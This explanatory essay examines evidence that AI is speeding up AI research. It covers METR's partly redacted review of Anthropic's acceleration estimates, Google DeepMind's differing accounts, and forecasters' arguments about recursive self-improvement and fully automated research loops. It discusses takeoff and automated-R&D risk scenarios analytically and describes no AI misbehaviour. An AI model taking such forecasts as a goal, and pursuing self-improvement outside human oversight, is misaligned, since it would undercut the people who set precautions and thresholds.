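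*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) notes that the interval covers only error in each model's score. Different assumptions about how the difficulty of tasks varies give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and METR found that most of these assumptions fit the data about equally well. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that the estimate drops to 1.4 when the analysis includes other companies' models. An earlier figure from Anthropic was 1.7, and *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (Infobae, 2026) explains that METR's is higher because it includes newer models that Anthropic hasn't released.

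| Analysis | Pace compared with the earlier rate |
|---|---|
| METR's main analysis | 1.9 (1.5 to 2.8) |
| Other assumptions about task difficulty | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| Other companies' models included | 1.4 |
| Anthropic's earlier figure, without the newest models | 1.7 |

Taking everything together, most of the METR staff on the project concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. They would not have been surprised by a true multiple of 1.3 or 3.

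This conclusion depends heavily on the newest models. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* lists three that finished training between July and October 2026. A single jump followed by a return to the old rate could explain the data from public models alone. The unreleased models make a lasting change more likely, but three models over a few months are a short trend.

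METR also lists ways it could be wrong. Anthropic's progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make the later rate look better by comparison. The index also favours tasks that are easy to check, where a research loop has its best evaluators, so progress on other work may have been slower. In the other direction, some growth rates had recently risen again, and the index has at times understated how much more useful new models were in practice.

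### How much of the acceleration AI caused

A company can progress faster for many reasons even if AI does none of its research, and one of them is a new kind of model. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found an earlier acceleration in three of four measures of AI progress, and the best explanation was the arrival of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Their scores rose two to three times as fast as those of other models.

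METR was confident that faster growth in training compute didn't explain Anthropic's acceleration. It tentatively estimated, partly by ruling out other causes, that about 80% of the current acceleration was due to AI. Rodriguez writes in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that hiring, new data or a research breakthrough might have started the acceleration but could not explain why it had lasted so long.

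The trend changed around October 2025, but the timing is not itself evidence that AI caused the change, because METR thinks other causes probably played a large part at that time. If AI now accounts for most of the acceleration, those other causes must have faded while AI's contribution grew to replace them. That could easily happen, because a breakthrough gives its largest gains early and models kept improving.

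Employees' own reports don't help much in estimating the speed-up. In informal Slack polls, answered with emoji, employees estimated on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times as productive. METR treated this as very weak evidence. One person interviewed thought that hiring was probably the biggest cause of the speed-up. Another said that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, and now tried many more. The second account supports the idea that making experiments quicker to implement changes what researchers do, as well as how fast they do it.

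If 80% of a doubling is due to AI, AI alone has raised the pace by a factor of about 1.7 if the causes multiply, or 1.8 if they add. Linch (2026), in *AI is already massively speeding up AI research*, points out that the research work itself must have sped up by more than this, since AI assistance doesn't directly give a company more chips or data. In a production function with equal weights, a 1.7-fold rise in output needs roughly 2.9 times the labour at an elasticity of substitution of 1, and 5.7 times at 0.5. Diminishing returns would raise both figures, because easy ideas run out first.

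Those figures are high but not absurd. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, used the eightfold rise in code per engineer at Anthropic to estimate that coding agents alone had more than doubled a researcher's effective output. He assumed that each line of code was as good as before. Others at METR disagree with his conclusion, and Anthropic thinks the eightfold figure overstates the productivity gain.

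### What METR said about limits

METR saw no evidence of a significant bottleneck over the next 12 months in algorithms, training compute, compute for experiments, or data. This is mild evidence against the most pessimistic row of the elasticity table. If compute and labour had equal weights and an elasticity of 0.5, a company that had become 1.7 times faster through extra labour would already be close to its ceiling of 2, and a shortage of compute for experiments should have been obvious. But METR isn't confident about this finding, and its view of the bottlenecks changed several times as it received more detailed information. The finding also doesn't rule out a shortage that begins in 18 months.

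Anthropic's staff told METR that AI sped up research mainly by assisting them, and METR found no highly significant contribution that AI had made fully on its own. Some signs suggested that autonomous work would soon play a larger part. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces a statement in which Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted many of METR's conclusions, including that the pace could increase further by default.

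Readers can't check much of this. METR kept control of its methods and conclusions, but Anthropic could remove any non-public information from the published version, and it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. McCandlish said the details were commercially sensitive and could show other companies how to go faster. METR acknowledges that the public has to rely on its judgement more than is ideal. The redacted material also had several plausible interpretations, so readers might still have disagreed if they had seen it.

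In August, Anthropic said publicly that AI was speeding up its research "but not yet by a factor of 2". METR, an outside group, had access to a private version of the same report, which had a central estimate just below 2. From the private version's figures, METR calculated that one of the company's leading indicators implied a speedup of 1.97. METR concluded that the public report understated the acceleration overall, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

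The difference matters because Anthropic has promised stronger precautions if progress reaches twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much and AI is a plausible cause. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) argues that models from July may already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold, but agrees that the catastrophic risk from them was low. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026), Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the assessment, thinks Anthropic has crossed the threshold for dramatic acceleration.

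### Google DeepMind's two accounts

In October 2026, Google DeepMind reported no significant speed-up in its own progress. According to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026), AI wrote most of the company's production code, but its internal index of capabilities had kept rising at a steady rate. One new model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored above the trend, which the company attributed to more compute and organisational investment.

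About 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. This figure is a share of changes, while h in Amdahl's law is a share of the work, so using it as h would give an invalid ceiling of 1.14. If a person spends one minute correcting a change that once took a day, the change still counts as needing a person, even though the work has become hundreds of times faster. OpenAI's figures on how often people intervene have the same problem. To calculate a ceiling, a company would have to report how much human time each result needs.

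Google's leaders have described things differently. According to therandomarchivist's *2027*, co-founder Sergey Brin said on 14 October that the company was starting to get onto an "RSI treadmill", with researchers and models working together on the next versions. Koray Kavukcuoglu, who leads Google DeepMind, went further in an interview published on 29 November, calling recursive self-improvement a major factor in the lab's recent gains, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases*.

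These statements may conflict less than they seem to. The October report covered how fast capabilities rose, and a company can release models more often without capabilities rising faster. Brin was also using "RSI" to mean people and models working together, which Google could have been doing all along. Something may have changed between October and late November, though six weeks is a short time for a new trend to show. The October report at least included measurements, while Kavukcuoglu gave a general assessment in an interview.

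The pace of progress may also have changed by different amounts at Anthropic and Google DeepMind. They measured progress with different indexes, and Anthropic may use AI more heavily in its research or have started from a slower rate. The drop from 1.9 to 1.4 when METR's analysis includes other companies' models is consistent with Anthropic having sped up more than its rivals. But the extra models could also have caused the drop by changing the index's estimates of how hard each benchmark is.

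### Why forecasters disagree

Forecasters have drawn very different conclusions from much of this evidence, and much of their disagreement is about whether the acceleration will compound. If the pace has doubled and stays there, the next three years would bring six years of progress at the old rate. If the pace instead doubled every year, they would bring 14 (2 + 4 + 8). The two cases would look the same after one year, because both would have brought two years of progress.

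The futurist Ramez Naam, in a guest post on Noah Smith's blog, expects very rapid progress but no runaway explosion. He estimates that the feedback from better AI to faster AI research would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger just to sustain itself.

A simple model shows what that would mean. Suppose a 1% improvement in AI speeds up research enough to bring a further k%, which in turn brings another k² per cent, and so on. For k below 1, the total is

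1 + k + k² + … = 1/(1 − k) per cent

If k has to reach 1 for the loop to sustain itself, feedback that is 5 to 10 times too weak has a k between 0.1 and 0.2. An initial 1% improvement then grows to a total of between 1.11% and 1.25% before the process dies out. Diminishing returns make k smaller, because each improvement is harder to find than the last.

METR's result doesn't refute this, because it is about how much AI has already raised the pace, while k depends on how much the next improvement will raise it further. For example, giving every researcher a good assistant could double the pace once without raising it again. But a large boost makes a very small k less plausible, especially if the boost grew as the models improved.

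Naam also compares benchmarks with OpenAI's records of real research tasks. The company's models succeeded without human intervention on 86% of tasks that would take a person less than 15 minutes, and their success rate was 80% for tasks of about 15 minutes. On METR's benchmark of coding tasks, Claude Mythos Preview reached the same 80% rate on tasks of three hours, and Naam extrapolates about 11 hours for GPT-6 Astra.

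An agent with an independent 86% chance of success on each of ten short tasks in a row would finish all ten without help only 22% of the time. Real agents can notice and repair some of their failures, so this figure is too low. OpenAI's measure may also be too strict, because researchers watching an agent may step in to save time when it would have recovered on its own. Naam accepts that the two sets of tasks differ, but thinks a gap this large should make people cautious about forecasts that rely on benchmarks.

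In *Lossy self-improvement*, Lambert (2026) doubts three assumptions behind an intelligence explosion: that the self-improvement loop is closed, that each round brings bigger gains than the last, and that the loop loses no efficiency as it runs. He argues that AI will become central to building AI, but that friction will keep progress closer to linear than exponential.

Agents are good at improving a single number, such as a model's prediction error, but a leading model has to do well on many things at once. This mismatch is one of the things that slows progress. The best researchers make many ideas work together, which is much harder to score. Lambert also expects more repetition as companies add agents and compute, which fits the evidence that AI systems converge on similar ideas. He also cites the "complexity brake" of Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen, who thought each advance in understanding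 intelligence makes the next one harder.

Lambert was writing in March 2026, before the wave of mathematical proofs and METR's report. The report counts somewhat against him, because a doubling of the pace is more than linear progress would produce. But Anthropic's index rose roughly linearly before October 2025 and may now be rising linearly at a faster rate. A single increase in the rate would still be closer to his view than to an explosion.

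Zvi Mowshowitz takes the risk of a fast takeoff more seriously. In his first response to METR's report, he notes that a naive extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement less than a year away. He points to the lack of clear bottlenecks and the agreement between METR's findings and what Anthropic and OpenAI had been saying for months. He is somewhat more cautious in his later post *Quickly, There's No Time*, where he forecasts when a system will be able to fully automate AI research. He puts the chance of this happening in 2027 at under 50%, "but not so far under", and would be surprised if nothing close to such a system existed by the end of 2028, unless people deliberately slow down.

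He was partly responding to the AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario *AI 2027*. Its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) converts METR's figures into a 1.7-fold speed-up due to AI, which puts progress about five months ahead of their scenario. All of them now expect a superhuman AI researcher to arrive in 2027 if there is no substantial, deliberate slowdown. They define that milestone as roughly the point where a company would rather dismiss all its human researchers than give up its AI ones. Before the report, the one who expected it soonest gave it a 50% chance of arriving before 2029.

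That is a large change of mind to base on one report about one company. It makes more sense if the forecasters had expected AI to contribute little so far, since a model of compounding progress is very sensitive to its starting point. For the same reason, they should reverse much of the change if the true acceleration is 1.3 or 1.4, or if AI's share of that acceleration is well below 80%.

### What speed reveals about closed loops

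Anthropic's progress came from people and AI working together, so it is poor evidence about a loop that runs without people. In the earlier example, people do 5% of the work and everything else runs ten times faster, which makes the whole project 6.9 times faster. If the company hands the people's part to agents that choose and check as well as people did, and ten times as fast, the speedup rises to 10. If the agents choose so badly that only a fifth as many projects produce useful results, the effective speedup falls to 2. The speedup measured before the handover would be 6.9 in both cases.

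The speed-ups reported so far are also too small to show whether there is a ceiling. By Amdahl's law, Anthropic's 1.7-fold speed-up is possible with any fixed human share of the work below about 59%, so people could be permanently needed for a third of the work, 5% of it, or none. A tenfold speed-up would require a human share below 10%, but it still couldn't show that the share was zero.

Slow progress would be equally hard to interpret. Google DeepMind's index might be steady because compute for experiments is short, because agents are being adopted more slowly, or because the index is insensitive to what agents improve. None of these explanations would show that a closed loop runs out of information or ideas.

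Progress could be fast even if closed loops are limited. If the speedup were capped at 20-fold, a company could still make in one year the progress that used to take two decades, with people choosing every question. Someone can therefore agree with Naam and Lambert that full autonomy is far off and still expect the next few years to be very disruptive. A loop that ran without people could also improve slowly if each large experiment took months.

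Removing people from one stage of the research at a time would give more direct evidence. A company could let agents choose the experiments for half of its projects, have people choose them for the other half, and compare the results on a test that neither group can see. The comparison would have to run for several generations of models, because agents can do well for a while by using up good questions that people had already found.
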